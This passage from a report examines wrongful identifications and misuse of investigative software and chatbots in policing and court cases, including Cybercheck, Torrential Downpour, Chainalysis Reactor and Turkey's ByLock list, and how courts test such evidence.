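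Dutch law offers more recourse. Anyone with a direct interest can complain to a court of appeal that the authorities have failed to prosecute, and the court can order them to do so. But if someone follows the intake software's advice not to file a report, the authorities have no report to refuse, and the court is unlikely to see the case.

Indian victims can ask a magistrate to order an investigation. For large losses, the government has tried to stop leaving it to officers to decide whether to register a case. Under a scheme that began in Delhi in 2025, a complaint about a loss of more than a million rupees automatically becomes a formal police case. Someone who has lost 900,000 rupees still depends on an officer to register the case, even if that was everything they had.

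Usually nobody is in a position to request a review of a CyberTip. When NCMEC labels a report informational, nobody in most countries routinely opens it. The provider has met its legal duty by sending the report, NCMEC has met its own by making it available, and the child in the picture does not know the report exists.

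## Cases of wrong identification and misuse, and who answered for them

People whom police wrongly arrest or search know that something went wrong, and some learn the cause, whereas a child in an unopened CyberTip cannot ask for a review. Their complaints, along with court filings and press reports, provide details of individual investigations that are missing from official totals. The British and American cases below involve internet address records, an image classifier, a tool said to place suspects at crime scenes, and a chatbot.

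### Wrong addresses in the United Kingdom

In July 2011 police arrested Nigel Lang at his home in Sheffield on suspicion of possessing indecent images of children. He lived there with his partner and their two-year-old son. Officers took the family's devices to examine them, and Lang moved in with his mother because he could not be alone with his son. About three weeks later the police told him they had found nothing and would take no further action.

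Lang spent years trying to learn why police had arrested him. In 2017, BuzzFeed News reported that Hertfordshire police had been looking for the user of a particular internet address, but someone had typed an extra digit when asking the internet company for the customer's details. The company correctly supplied the details for the address it was given, and officers in South Yorkshire arrested Lang based on those details.

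A mistyped internet address is hard to detect. A bank card number contains a check digit, calculated from the other digits, so a website can reject most mistyped numbers at once. Internet addresses have no such digit. An officer might type 203.0.113.77 instead of 203.0.113.7. Both are valid addresses, and each may belong to a real household. Only someone who compares the request with the original record can see the mistake.

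At the time, an investigator applied for customer details, a trained specialist in the force handled the request, and a senior officer authorised it. The senior officer mainly had to decide whether the intrusion was necessary and proportionate. One extra digit in the request would not change that assessment, so the officer could do the job conscientiously and still approve the incorrect request.

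Hertfordshire police settled out of court in 2016, paying Lang £60,000. No officer appears to have faced public discipline. The officers who arrested him probably had a defence, because English law lets an officer form a reasonable suspicion from what colleagues report, even if the report later proves wrong. In Elish's terms, they risked becoming the moral crumple zone, but the force that made the mistake paid the compensation.

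Lang's arrest was one of a series. Until 2017 the Interception of Communications Commissioner, a senior former judge, inspected how police and other public bodies obtained communications data and published yearly counts of errors. According to the report for 2012, mistakes had led to six people being wrongly detained or accused of crimes. For 2015 the commissioner, Sir Stanley Burnton, reported 1,199 errors, 23 of them serious. He attributed 14 of the serious ones to human error and nine to technical faults.

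Even an officer who copies every digit correctly can misread an American date, taking 4 May for 5 April, or forget to convert the time, as the analyst did in the invented case of the grandfather's photograph. A second person can catch either mistake by checking the request against the provider's log.

A software fault can produce a wrong identification even when the officer has done everything right. Suppose an internet company's lookup program ignores British Summer Time. From March to October, it would return whoever held the IP address an hour before or after the time requested. Most customers keep an address for longer than that, so most answers would still be right and nobody would have an obvious reason to suspect the others. An officer who double-checked the request would find no mistake in it. The company could find the fault by running lookups on accounts whose owners it already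 knows, and one repair would correct every future answer. But it would still have to trace the earlier wrong answers, some of which might already have led to searches. In Turkey, prosecutors acknowledged in 2017 that they had wrongly listed thousands of people as users of the ByLock messaging app.

In his report for 2016, Burnton wrote that mistakes in matching internet addresses to customers were "far more common than is acceptable", especially in child sexual exploitation cases. Some of the people affected were arrested, had their children taken into care, and had to tell their employers. His office recommended that officers copy addresses electronically instead of retyping them, and look up more than one login where the provider has recorded several. If two logins from the same account lead to unrelated households, one of the results may be wrong, and the police can find out which before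 they visit either home.

The commissioner was a forum in Bovens's sense, since forces had to report and explain their errors to him, but he could impose few penalties and generally did not name the force responsible. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced the office with an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must tell a person about a serious error that affected them if this is in the public interest. The person can then take the case to a tribunal, which can award compensation. The duty to tell people would have saved Lang years of enquiries. But it covers only errors by public authorities, so if an internet company's own program picked the wrong customer, the Act does not oblige the commissioner to tell that customer.

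### The father who lost his Google account

Lang's case began with a person's mistake, which a machine passed on. In another case, in February 2021, a person at Google approved a machine's mistake. Writers often date this second case to August 2022, when Kashmir Hill made it public in the *New York Times*.

A father in San Francisco, whom Hill calls Mark, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. It was a weekend during the pandemic, so a nurse asked the parents to send photographs before an emergency video consultation. Mark took them on his phone, which automatically copied its pictures to Google's servers. The doctor looked at the photographs and prescribed antibiotics, which cured the infection.

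Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account because of "harmful content". Its classifier had flagged them.

A Google employee or contractor looked at the photographs before the company reported Mark to NCMEC. This review came early enough to prevent harm, but the reviewer agreed with the classifier. Google told Hill that paediatricians train its reviewers to recognise rashes and similar conditions, and that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in these pictures. The reviewers did not have the nurse's request or the doctor's diagnosis. Somebody who sees only close-up pictures of a child's genitals, one of them showing an adult's hand, may have no reliable way to tell whether they are medical or abusive.

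Google's staff then searched the rest of the account and found a video from about six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer open the video but thought it must show his wife and son one morning. The search could have helped the reviewers notice that they were dealing with an ordinary family, but Google considered the video problematic too and treated it as further evidence.

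San Francisco police received the report and obtained warrants for everything in Mark's account, including his searches, messages, photographs and location history. The investigator, Nicholas Hillard, concluded that no crime had occurred. He could not reach Mark because Mark's email and phone number had both depended on the disabled account. Mark learned of the investigation and its result from an envelope the police mailed him in December 2021.

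This human review succeeded, but it involved going through years of Mark's private life. That search gave Hillard more context than Google's reviewer had, because he could read the messages around the photographs. A better check at Google, such as asking Mark for an explanation, would have been much less intrusive, although a company would hesitate to alert a customer who might really be abusing a child.

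Mark had explained the infection when he first appealed, and Google had refused without giving a reason. He appealed again with the police report, and Google refused again. Hillard said he could do nothing about the account. Mark lost more than a decade of email, contacts and photographs, including pictures of his son's first years. He decided against suing after a lawyer estimated it would cost about $7,000.

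A lawsuit would have been hard to win anyway. US law protects providers from most claims over reports they make to NCMEC unless they acted maliciously or recklessly, and Google's terms of service give it wide freedom to close accounts. In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms an internal appeal and access to an outside dispute body, but these rights do not generally extend to private cloud storage, where Mark's photographs were.

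Google stood by its decision. The police answered for their part to a limited extent, by telling Mark what they had done, why, and with what result, while Google gave its explanation to a journalist. The police were deciding whether Mark had committed a crime and Google whether he had broken its rules, which would justify different answers in some cases, such as those involving lawful but disturbing pictures. It is hard to see why the answers should differ in this case, when the only suspicion against him was the one the police had investigated and rejected.

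Hill found a second father, in Houston, with almost the same story. He had photographed his son's infection for a paediatrician, and the police cleared him as soon as he showed them the messages. He did not get his account back either. In 2021 Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material. Two wrong decisions are very little evidence about the rest, and most of the account holders who had such material would not have gone to a newspaper.

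### Cybercheck

Cybercheck gave police a much bolder kind of output, a claim about where a suspect had been. Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold it to American police forces as an automated tool that used only "open source" data, meaning information anyone can obtain without a warrant. The program assembled what the company called a cyber profile from a person's names, aliases, email addresses, phone numbers, internet addresses and other identifiers, then reported that the profile had "pinged" a wireless device near the scene, often years earlier. By 2024 police had used it in thousands of cases.

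The first problem is the ping records, which a program that searches public data would not normally find. Phones send out short signals, or pings, when they search for wireless networks, and a router may log them. But the log normally stays on the router, whose owner rarely keeps it for years and has no reason to publish it. When someone asked the company where the records came from, an employee replied by email that there was "no specific single source".

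One of the murder cases in which police used Cybercheck came from Midland County, Texas, where the victim's burned body lay in a field by a road. Cybercheck reported, with a stated accuracy of 97.25%, that the suspect's profile had pinged a wireless LaserJet printer near the scene on the day the body was found. To measure accuracy that precisely, a developer would need to test the program on a large set of cases in which the true location was known and count how often it was right. The company published no such test, so the figure could be a score that the program gives itself, in which case a detective could not use it to judge how often the program is wrong.

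The strongest evidence against Cybercheck came from Akron, Ohio. The Law Reporters' *Legal Challenges Mount Against AI Software Used in Thousands of Criminal Cases* reports that the city had signed a $25,000 contract for the tool. In one of Akron's murder cases, a forensics company that reviewed the evidence found that the program had produced two identical reports with different dates, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Reports that reconstruct a person's movements from data about different days should differ, so at least one of the two could not have been a genuine reconstruction.

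The police had the first chance to catch this. A detective could have asked for the log behind a ping, or sent Global Intelligence a test query about an officer whose movements were known. The company said that analysts working with police manually replicated its findings, and that cases went forward only on evidence that agencies had verified. If so, the analysts on the Akron case missed a fault that anyone could have found by comparing two documents. Someone reviewing the evidence for court found it after prosecutors had already charged a person with murder.

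New York State Police cited Cybercheck in 2023 when they charged Edward Holley with the 2003 murder of Megan McDonald. Gomez (2024), in *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police*, reported on messages between an investigator and the company's founder, Adam Mosher, who both knew that county prosecutors had concerns about the evidence. Police still used it in the criminal complaint, and Gomez reported that it might never be usable in court.

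Mosher often testified about the tool himself. In April 2024, defence lawyers in Akron accused him in a court filing of lying under oath about his expertise and about where police had used Cybercheck. One lawyer said Mosher had claimed to have testified in trials that never took place and had cited a university peer review that nobody carried out. These allegations come from lawyers who represented murder defendants and had every reason to attack him, but it is easy to check whether a trial took place. Mosher did not respond to detailed press questions about the filing, and the company declined to comment, citing the court proceedings.

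Defendants in several of these cases kept the Cybercheck evidence out of court but did not get an explanation. According to AI Incident Database's *Cybercheck*, prosecutors withdrew the evidence from multiple cases after defendants challenged it, and judges in New York and Ohio barred it in others. Withdrawing a report does not undo its effect on the investigation. If a false ping led detectives to a man and they then found a witness who picked him out, the witness can still testify. Where Cybercheck only gave the police a lead, defence lawyers may never have learned that they used it.

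As of late 2026, neither Mosher nor Global Intelligence appears to have faced a criminal charge or a court judgment over the reports. American law helps explain this. In *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983), the Supreme Court held that people cannot bring a federal civil rights claim for damages against a witness over trial testimony, even if it was false. The remaining option is a perjury charge, which requires proof that the witness knew the statement was untrue. The prosecutors responsible for bringing that charge might be the same ones who called Mosher as their expert, and a conviction would give everyone found guilty with his help a reason to appeal.

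Matthias's responsibility gap does not explain the outcome well. Cybercheck may have been opaque, but that was because its owner refused to open it to inspection. The police who bought it, the detectives who swore to its results, and the prosecutors who put its founder on the stand all had a duty to ask how it worked. The defendants who exposed its faults could make prosecutors drop the evidence, but they could not make any of these people answer for using it.

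### Derbyshire

The two inquiries into Derbyshire Constabulary, in the English Midlands, concern officers who allegedly misused a general-purpose chatbot. Rape is the only type of case that press reports have identified, and none of the cases is known to involve cybercrime. The inquiries are relevant here because police use the same chatbots to prepare paperwork for every kind of crime.

In June 2026 the force announced a criminal investigation into an officer for allegedly perverting the course of justice by using AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the force had taken the officer off frontline duties but had made no arrests, and that prosecutors were contacting defence teams and courts about cases that might be affected. Police Professional's *Why police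 have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, reports that by August several rape convictions were under review. A detective was alleged to have told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions, but nobody had been charged.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, is conducting the other inquiry. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported in October that a senior detective is alleged to have used Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions during investigations, and to have entered sensitive case details into it. Derbyshire police had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting and summarising, on condition that officers did not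 enter operational, sensitive or personal data. The force referred the matter to the IOPC on 23 June 2026 after an internal review, and the inquiry began in August.

The two inquiries probably concern different officers. Daily News' *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records* calls the earlier matter a separate incident involving another officer, but this is weak support because the article is a short summary that cites no source. The dates and allegations also suggest two officers, since the force had already opened its criminal investigation when it made the referral, and one inquiry is about evidence while the other is about an investigator's own decisions. But the force has not named the first officer or disclosed that officer's role, and a single officer can face a criminal and a misconduct inquiry at once.

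Neither inquiry has produced a finding. Perverting the course of justice requires intent, so an officer who carelessly passed on false information from a chatbot would not be guilty of it. Gross misconduct is a breach of professional standards serious enough to justify dismissal, and a panel can find it proved on the balance of probabilities. The detective has received a notice of gross misconduct, which only tells an officer what the allegation is.

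The allegations about Copilot concern the log in which senior investigators record their decisions and reasons so that they can be held accountable. Daily News notes that defence lawyers can examine this log for flaws at trial. If a detective decides not to pursue a second suspect and then asks a chatbot to justify the decision, the log will contain a fluent argument that the detective may never have considered beforehand. A barrister who questions the detective about it will be testing the chatbot's reasoning. Asking the chatbot how it arrived at the argument would not help much because, as Thorne points out, its explanation may also have been made up.

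The officer should have been the first to check the paperwork. Supervisors and prosecutors read the finished version, but it is hard to tell a well-written false statement from a true one without going back to the interview recording or the phone data. Thorne likewise distinguishes a person who finds a document reasonable from one who compares it with the underlying evidence.

So far, the people affected have obtained a review of their cases. Defendants may be able to appeal if the review finds that false material contributed to a conviction, but no court is known to have quashed one. Because of paperwork she never saw, a complainant whose attacker was convicted on sound evidence may also have to wait months to learn whether the conviction will stand.

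West Midlands Police used the chatbot Copilot while preparing material on whether to ban supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in November 2025. Copilot described disorder at an earlier match that had never taken place. The episode contributed to the chief constable's decision to retire early in January 2026, according to Police Professional. The error was easy to expose because anyone could look up whether the match had happened, whereas few defendants could so easily check an invented line in a case file.

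### How mistakes come to light

| Case | Check that failed | Who answered | What the affected people obtained | How the mistake surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigel Lang | Comparing the request with the original address | Hertfordshire police | £60,000 | His own enquiries and legal claim |
| Mark | Google's review before reporting | Google explained itself only to the press | Cleared by police, but lost his account | Police investigation |
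| Cybercheck | Testing the tool before relying on it | Nobody, apparently | Withdrawal or exclusion of evidence in some cases | Challenges by defence lawyers |
| Derbyshire | Not yet established | Two inquiries, no findings | A review of some convictions | In the Copilot inquiry, an internal review by the force |

Cases like these become known when somebody has the time, money or legal help to find out what went wrong. Lang pursued his case for years. Mark had once worked as a software engineer on tools for removing flagged videos, so he had some idea what had happened. The Cybercheck defendants faced murder charges, which gave their lawyers strong reasons to hire experts. In a fraud case worth a few thousand pounds, an expert could cost more than the sum in dispute. A person who accepts a caution, or who pleads guilty to avoid a trial, may never see the output that led the police to them.

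The British error reports come closest to giving a rate of wrong identification. Public authorities acquired about 761,700 items of communications data in 2015, so the 1,199 known errors amount to roughly one in 635 items, and the serious errors to one in 33,000. But most of those items were phone records and other data, where a mistake rarely sends officers to a stranger's house. The totals do not show what share of internet address lookups led police to the wrong home. They also include only the errors that somebody noticed, and police who search a house and find nothing may not know whether they had the wrong address or the suspect had thrown away the laptop.

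Misuse of chatbots is even harder to count. When asked, Dorset Police found no officers or staff who had faced disciplinary proceedings for misusing AI between January 2023 and May 2026. Perhaps nobody there misused it, but Derbyshire might have given the same answer in May 2026, a month before its own inquiry became public.

Errors that a reviewer catches in time leave even less of a record. In Utah, an AI program that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. According to TechSpot, someone noticed the error before the report was submitted, and the story spread because it was funny. But when an analyst corrects an extra digit in an internet address, no newspaper reports it. Reviewers may have stopped a hundred wrong arrests for every one like Nigel Lang's, or none, and it is impossible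 to tell which from the cases that reach the public. Finding out would require giving reviewers outputs known to be wrong and counting how many they catch.

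## How courts test evidence produced by investigative software

Once a case goes to court, the defence has a strong reason to look for mistakes in the software that led police to the defendant. Defence lawyers found Cybercheck's faults this way. What they can find depends on what the prosecution discloses and what a judge will order it to disclose.

### What a defendant needs

The defendant first needs the tool's output, such as a report that a certain internet address offered a certain file. An expert can do little with that alone. Logs, which record what the tool did at each step, let the expert compare the report with traces on the defendant's computer. An error rate shows a jury how often the tool produces false reports of this kind. But the logs come from the same tool as the output, and a developer may have measured the error rate under easy conditions, so the expert may also need to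 run the tool on files with a known history.

In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16 lets defendants inspect government-held items that are "material" to preparing the defence. A defendant must point to specific facts that make the item useful, and a general wish to check the software is not enough. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 covers expert testimony. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* ruling, judges consider whether the expert's method has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it errs, and whether the field accepts it. A judge may admit testimony based on a method that does badly on one of these points.

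Defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, but they cannot cross-examine a program. In *United States v. Celnik* (2026), a non-binding Ninth Circuit decision, the defendant objected to logs from Torrential Downpour, a police program that looks for CSAM on file-sharing networks. The person who had typed the internet address into the program might since have died. The judges held that this did not matter, because the logs recorded only what the program did after receiving those characters and were not a person's statement. The prosecution still had to show what the characters meant. An employee of the internet company linked the address to Celnik, and other evidence linked the file hashes to illegal pictures.

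This makes access to the program more important. If the defence cannot question the machine, testing it is the nearest substitute.

### The FBI's modified LimeWire

In June 2007 two FBI agents downloaded CSAM from an internet address registered to Max Budziak in California. They used EP2P, the FBI's version of a file-sharing program called LimeWire. Ordinary LimeWire assembles a file from pieces supplied by several users. According to the FBI, EP2P downloads the whole file from one user, so an agent can identify who distributed it.

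When agents searched Budziak's computer in July, they found CSAM, including some of the files they had downloaded. But the copies all had creation dates of 2 July or later, which was after the downloads. The distribution charge therefore depended heavily on whether EP2P had worked as the FBI described.

Budziak asked three times for the program or its technical specifications. His expert's evidence suggested that the agents might have received only fragments from a folder of incomplete files, which would make it less likely that he had knowingly shared them. Other evidence suggested that EP2P might be able to override a user's sharing settings. The government replied that its logs showed he would find nothing helpful. The trial judge refused all three requests, and a jury convicted him.

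The appeal judges disagreed with the refusals. In *United States v. Budziak* (2012), Judge Tashima compared the program to a drug-sniffing dog, whose training records the defence had been entitled to see in an earlier case. Budziak had been able to question the government's expert, but not effectively without background material. Tashima wrote that defendants "should not have to rely solely on the government's word", especially when only the government has the software. The trial court had to determine whether the missing material could have changed the verdict.

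The government then disclosed that it had lost or destroyed EP2P's source code. The trial judge dismissed the two distribution counts but restored the possession conviction, and sentenced Budziak to time served plus five years of supervision. He appealed again, asking for the whole case to be dismissed. The Ninth Circuit refused in *United States v. Max Budziak* (2015), partly because he had earlier said that he did not need the source code. He had also formally admitted the facts that made up the possession offence, and those did not depend on EP2P.

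### A defence test of Torrential Downpour

Budziak's success did not give every defendant access to police software. In *United States v. Gonzales* (2019), Judge David Campbell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona ruled on the same day on two requests for Torrential Downpour and granted only one.

Torrential Downpour works on BitTorrent, a network where users download pieces of a file from one another. A user starts with a torrent, a small text file with instructions for finding and assembling the pieces. The program connects to the IP address of a user who has shown interest in a known illegal torrent and tries to download the files from that address alone.

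An FBI agent said he had used the program to download videos from Anthony Gonzales's address on eight occasions. Gonzales lived with his parents and siblings and told agents he had used a tablet to view CSAM. The FBI found other illegal files on the tablet, but none of the videos the agent said he had downloaded. Gonzales's expert, Tami Loehrs, explained that a person can have a torrent without downloading the files it describes, and that the program might have obtained the videos from somebody else. The government cited the program's logs. Judge Campbell replied that if the program was flawed, its logs probably were too.

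The court refused the other defendant, Aaron Ordonez's, request. The FBI had found the downloaded files in his computer's recycle bin, and he offered no expert evidence that anything had gone wrong. In *Pirosko* (2015), the Sixth Circuit had refused a similar request because the defendant claimed only that he might find a fault if he could examine the software.

This rule seems partly circular, since a defendant needs evidence of a fault to get the tool that might reveal one. An expert can look for that evidence on the defendant's own device first, as Loehrs did, but this requires money for an expert, and a fault that leaves no trace on the device will stay hidden.

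The government's main objection was that disclosure would help offenders. The FBI agent testified that people could use a leaked copy to develop ways to avoid detection. Courts recognise a privilege for secret investigative methods, which grew out of a 1957 Supreme Court case about informants, and weigh it against the defendant's need for disclosure. Campbell found the risk serious enough to refuse Gonzales a copy, but let Loehrs examine the program at a police site, which the agent himself had said would pose no security risk. The government's argument therefore supports withholding copies but gives little reason to refuse supervised tests.

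Loehrs and a colleague spent three days testing Torrential Downpour at an FBI office in Phoenix in October 2019. Using lawful files, they acted as the suspect on one computer while an agent ran the program on another. Campbell described the results in a second order, *United States v. Gonzales* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona.

| Question | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
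| Can the program download a file that the suspect has deleted? | 8 | No |
| Can it download a file that the suspect has moved out of the shared folder? | 8 | No |
| Does it turn to other users when the suspect's computer cannot supply the file? | 10 | No |
| Do its logs record addresses, hashes and other details correctly? | 10 | No obvious errors |
| Does it pass the files on to other users? | Not stated | No evidence of it |

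Loehrs nevertheless reported failure rates of 10% for deleted files and 40% for moved ones. In those trials, the suspect's file-sharing program had not detected that the file was gone and announced that it still had it. Torrential Downpour recorded the announcement, tried to download the file and received nothing. Campbell did not count this as a failure, because the false announcement came from the suspect's computer and no file was transferred.

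He was right about a charge of distribution, which requires an actual download. But the logs in those trials recorded the suspect's computer as having all the files when it did not. An officer who relied on that entry to apply for a warrant, without a completed download, could mislead a judge.

Ten trials are also too few to reliably catch an occasional error. If a program attributed one download in twenty to the wrong computer, all ten trials would still come out correct about 60% of the time. A basic design flaw would probably show up at once, but a fault that appears only when the program is busy might not. Loehrs's colleague raised that possibility, asking whether the program could confuse two computers at the same address or two searches running at once. The detective who helped create the program explained that each connection is separate and that the operating system, not Torrential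 Downpour, manages it. Campbell thought confusion highly unlikely but allowed both tests, because the claim that the files came from one source was central to the case.

Judge Campbell refused to order a test by an outside laboratory. Rule 16 requires the government to hand over what it has, and he found nothing in the rule that could force it to run new tests. Gonzales could only tell the jury that nobody had independently tested the program.

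### Dropping the case to keep the secret

A prosecutor who loses a dispute over disclosure can drop the case. In April 2019, ProPublica's *Prosecutors Dropping Child Porn Charges After Software Tools Are Questioned* identified more than a dozen cases since 2011 that were dismissed after the defence challenged the findings of investigative software, or after the government or the maker refused to share the software.

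Police found illegal files on the computer of Todd Hartman, a California man, with the help of the Child Protection System, a set of programs that a non-profit organisation maintains. His lawyer argued that the software had accessed files Hartman wasn't sharing, and a federal judge ordered the prosecution to disclose the software. In January 2016 the prosecutor asked for more time, then dropped the case in a one-sentence filing. State prosecutors later charged Hartman under California law.

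In an Arizona case against Tom Tolworthy, the University of Massachusetts objected to releasing Torrential Downpour, which it had developed, and mentioned an FBI grant worth $440,000 a year. Prosecutors dismissed the charges but later filed new ones relating partly to files on another computer.

These dismissals do not show that the software was wrong, because a prosecutor may drop a case to protect a tool that works well and is needed in other cases. A guilty person may then go free. But dismissal prevents a court from finding out whether the tool works. Human Rights Watch (2019), which had asked the Justice Department about the Child Protection System, questioned whether anyone had tested the system sufficiently. A dozen cases is also a small fraction of the hundreds that prosecutors brought in those years, most of which ended in guilty pleas.

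### Wallet clustering in the Bitcoin Fog trial

Cryptocurrency tracing is easier to check than the results of a police program kept secret, because the ledger is public. The leading US ruling on such tracing comes from the trial of Roman Sterlingov in Washington. Prosecutors accused him of running Bitcoin Fog, a "mixer" that pooled customers' bitcoin to hide where it came from. They relied partly on the company Chainalysis's tracing program, Reactor, which attributed more than 900,000 addresses to the service.

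Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) describes three rules Reactor uses to group addresses into clusters. The first, "co-spending", relies on the usual assumption that addresses funding the same payment have one owner, because the sender needs a private key, a kind of password, for each. If addresses A and B fund one payment and B and C fund another, all three join the same cluster. The second uses patterns of behaviour typical of a particular service. The third adds information from outside the ledger, such as leaked data, court documents and exchange records.

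Co-spending is the best established of the three rules. The second is harder for an outsider to check. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog that reproduces part of the court's opinion, explains that it can depend on exact time windows for each service. The court treated these windows as sensitive because a service that knew them could change its behaviour. The FBI made the same argument about Torrential Downpour.

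Sterlingov's lawyers called Reactor "junk science". Nobody had peer-reviewed the program as a whole, and Chainalysis had not compiled an error rate. An expert from a rival firm, CipherTrace, had written that Reactor's attributions were "unverifiable". However, Mastercard, which owned CipherTrace, withdrew her testimony in February 2024, saying that the data she relied on could not be verified (Fortune, 2024).

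Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) accepted that the company kept no central record of errors but found substantial evidence that Reactor was reliable and, if anything, too cautious. An FBI analyst testified that he had used it since 2016 and that exchanges' records regularly confirmed its attributions. When undercover agents sent payments through Bitcoin Fog, Reactor attributed the addresses correctly, and the analyst confirmed this by hand. A competitor's program produced similar though slightly different clusters. Sterlingov had testified before the trial that Reactor had correctly linked his accounts to Bitcoin Fog.

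The government also had an accuracy figure of 99.9146%, based on a review of a set of clustered addresses by a defendant in another case who was cooperating with prosecutors. Unlike the percentage on a Cybercheck report, this figure came from comparing the output with the knowledge of someone who could recognise mistakes. It implies about one error in 1,170 addresses. If the same rate applied to Bitcoin Fog, roughly 770 of the 900,000 addresses would be wrong.

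But the rate may not apply to other services, because clustering errors are uneven. A single false link can merge two large clusters and misattribute thousands of addresses, so a program may be nearly perfect on one service and badly wrong on another. Confirmation from exchanges has a similar limit, because exchanges answer subpoenas and keep customer records, while the operators of illegal services usually do neither.

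The missing error rate was therefore a real weakness. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test*, the official notes to Rule 702 say judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of a method's error rate. Investigators check Reactor's attributions against exchange records every day, so Chainalysis could presumably count how often the attributions are wrong.

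Moss still had good reasons to let the jury hear the evidence. Anyone can check a co-spending cluster against the public ledger with, in his words, "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work". The defence had received extensive information about how Reactor worked, although TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows*, an article on an advocacy site, says the court denied the defence access to the source code. Prosecutors also used forum posts, internet address records and material that Sterlingov had with him. This other evidence mattered because a correct cluster shows which addresses belong to a service but not who runs it.

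The jury convicted him in March 2024, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years. On appeal, he argues that prosecutors did not connect him to a crime in Washington and relied on circumstantial forensic evidence (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). The D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on 12 May 2026. The judges seemed unsure how to rule (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial*). The Rage, a news site, reports that the hearing was mainly about venue, or whether Washington was the right place to try him. If he wins on that point, the court may not need to decide whether Moss was right about Reactor.

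### Turkey's list of ByLock users

Mistakes in one American tool usually come before a court one defendant at a time, but in Turkey a single list of names led to prosecutions across the country. The authorities blamed a failed coup in July 2016 on the movement led by the preacher Fethullah Gülen, which they regard as a terrorist organisation. They treated use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, as strong evidence of membership. The intelligence service had obtained data from ByLock's server, and investigators matched it with phone companies' records to identify users.

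According to the ECHR Blog (2023), the authorities' count of people who had downloaded ByLock fell from over a million to 215,000, then to 102,000 and finally to 91,000. In December 2017, prosecutors in Ankara acknowledged that more than 11,000 phone numbers had been wrongly linked to the app. Other apps, including ones for music and prayer times, had contained code that silently connected people's phones to ByLock's server. The connection records were accurate, but inferring from them that the phones' owners had used ByLock was a mistake.

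Such a mistake is almost impossible to find from the list alone. To show that another app was responsible, the accused would need the underlying records, including times and the other connections the phone made just before.

Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher dismissed by emergency decree, did not get the data. A Turkish court convicted him of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because it found he had used ByLock. He took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in 2020 (Turkut 2023, *'Article 7' Shockwaves, ByLock and Beyond*). The Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, ruled in his favour in September 2023.

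The European Court of Human Rights found by 16 votes to 1 that his trial had been unfair, according to its *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). The legal directory Global Law Experts explains that the intelligence service's data was not in the case file and that the Turkish courts had disregarded his request to see it. The Strasbourg judges asked whether he had had a fair chance to challenge the data, much as Tashima had asked in Budziak's case. They did not try to determine whether the data was accurate.

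The judges also found, by 11 votes to 6, a breach of the rule that nobody may be punished without a clear law. Turkish courts had treated use of ByLock as proof of criminal intent, which created an "almost automatic presumption of guilt", according to JURIST's *ECHR rules Turkey breached rights convention in ByLock messaging app case* (2023). This problem would remain even if every name on the list were correct, because a tool can establish that somebody used an app, but the court still has to decide what that person meant to do.

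About 8,500 similar applications were waiting in Strasbourg at the time, and the judges told Turkey to deal with the problem generally. They considered a new trial the best remedy for Yalçınkaya, if he asked for one, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). A court in Kayseri retried him and convicted him again in September 2024. In 2025 the Strasbourg court found that Turkey had violated another 239 people's right to a fair trial, Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) reports. The Strasbourg court can find violations and award money, but it cannot overturn a Turkish conviction.

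### Proposed Rule 707

The *Daubert* questions apply to expert witnesses, so a party might avoid them by presenting a program's conclusion through a witness who only ran the program and cannot explain how it works. In 2025 a committee of the US federal courts proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the text in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, if a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion coming from a witness, the judge could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's standards. The rule would exempt the output of "basic scientific instruments".

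Supporters of the rule argue that a conclusion does not become more reliable because a machine reached it. Opponents mostly accept the rule's aim but dislike its wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. It also argued, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), that the rule could encourage unreliable evidence. This is plausible, because a rule for admitting a program's conclusions without an expert may suggest that an expert is unnecessary. Other opponents feared long disputes over side issues or thought it too early to write a rule at all.

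Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled after two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the senior rules committee sent it back for revision and further study in June 2026. The drafters planned a conference with technical experts for 15 October, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The rule is therefore still a proposal in December 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years.

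Rule 707 would have changed little in the cases above. Experts presented the Reactor evidence, so Rule 702 already applied. Torrential Downpour's logs record the program's own actions, and a judge might not treat them as equivalent to expert opinion. Many police cases go to state courts, which have their own evidence rules. Most importantly, Rule 707 concerns what a jury may hear and would give the defence no new right to test a program.

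### The English presumption that computers work

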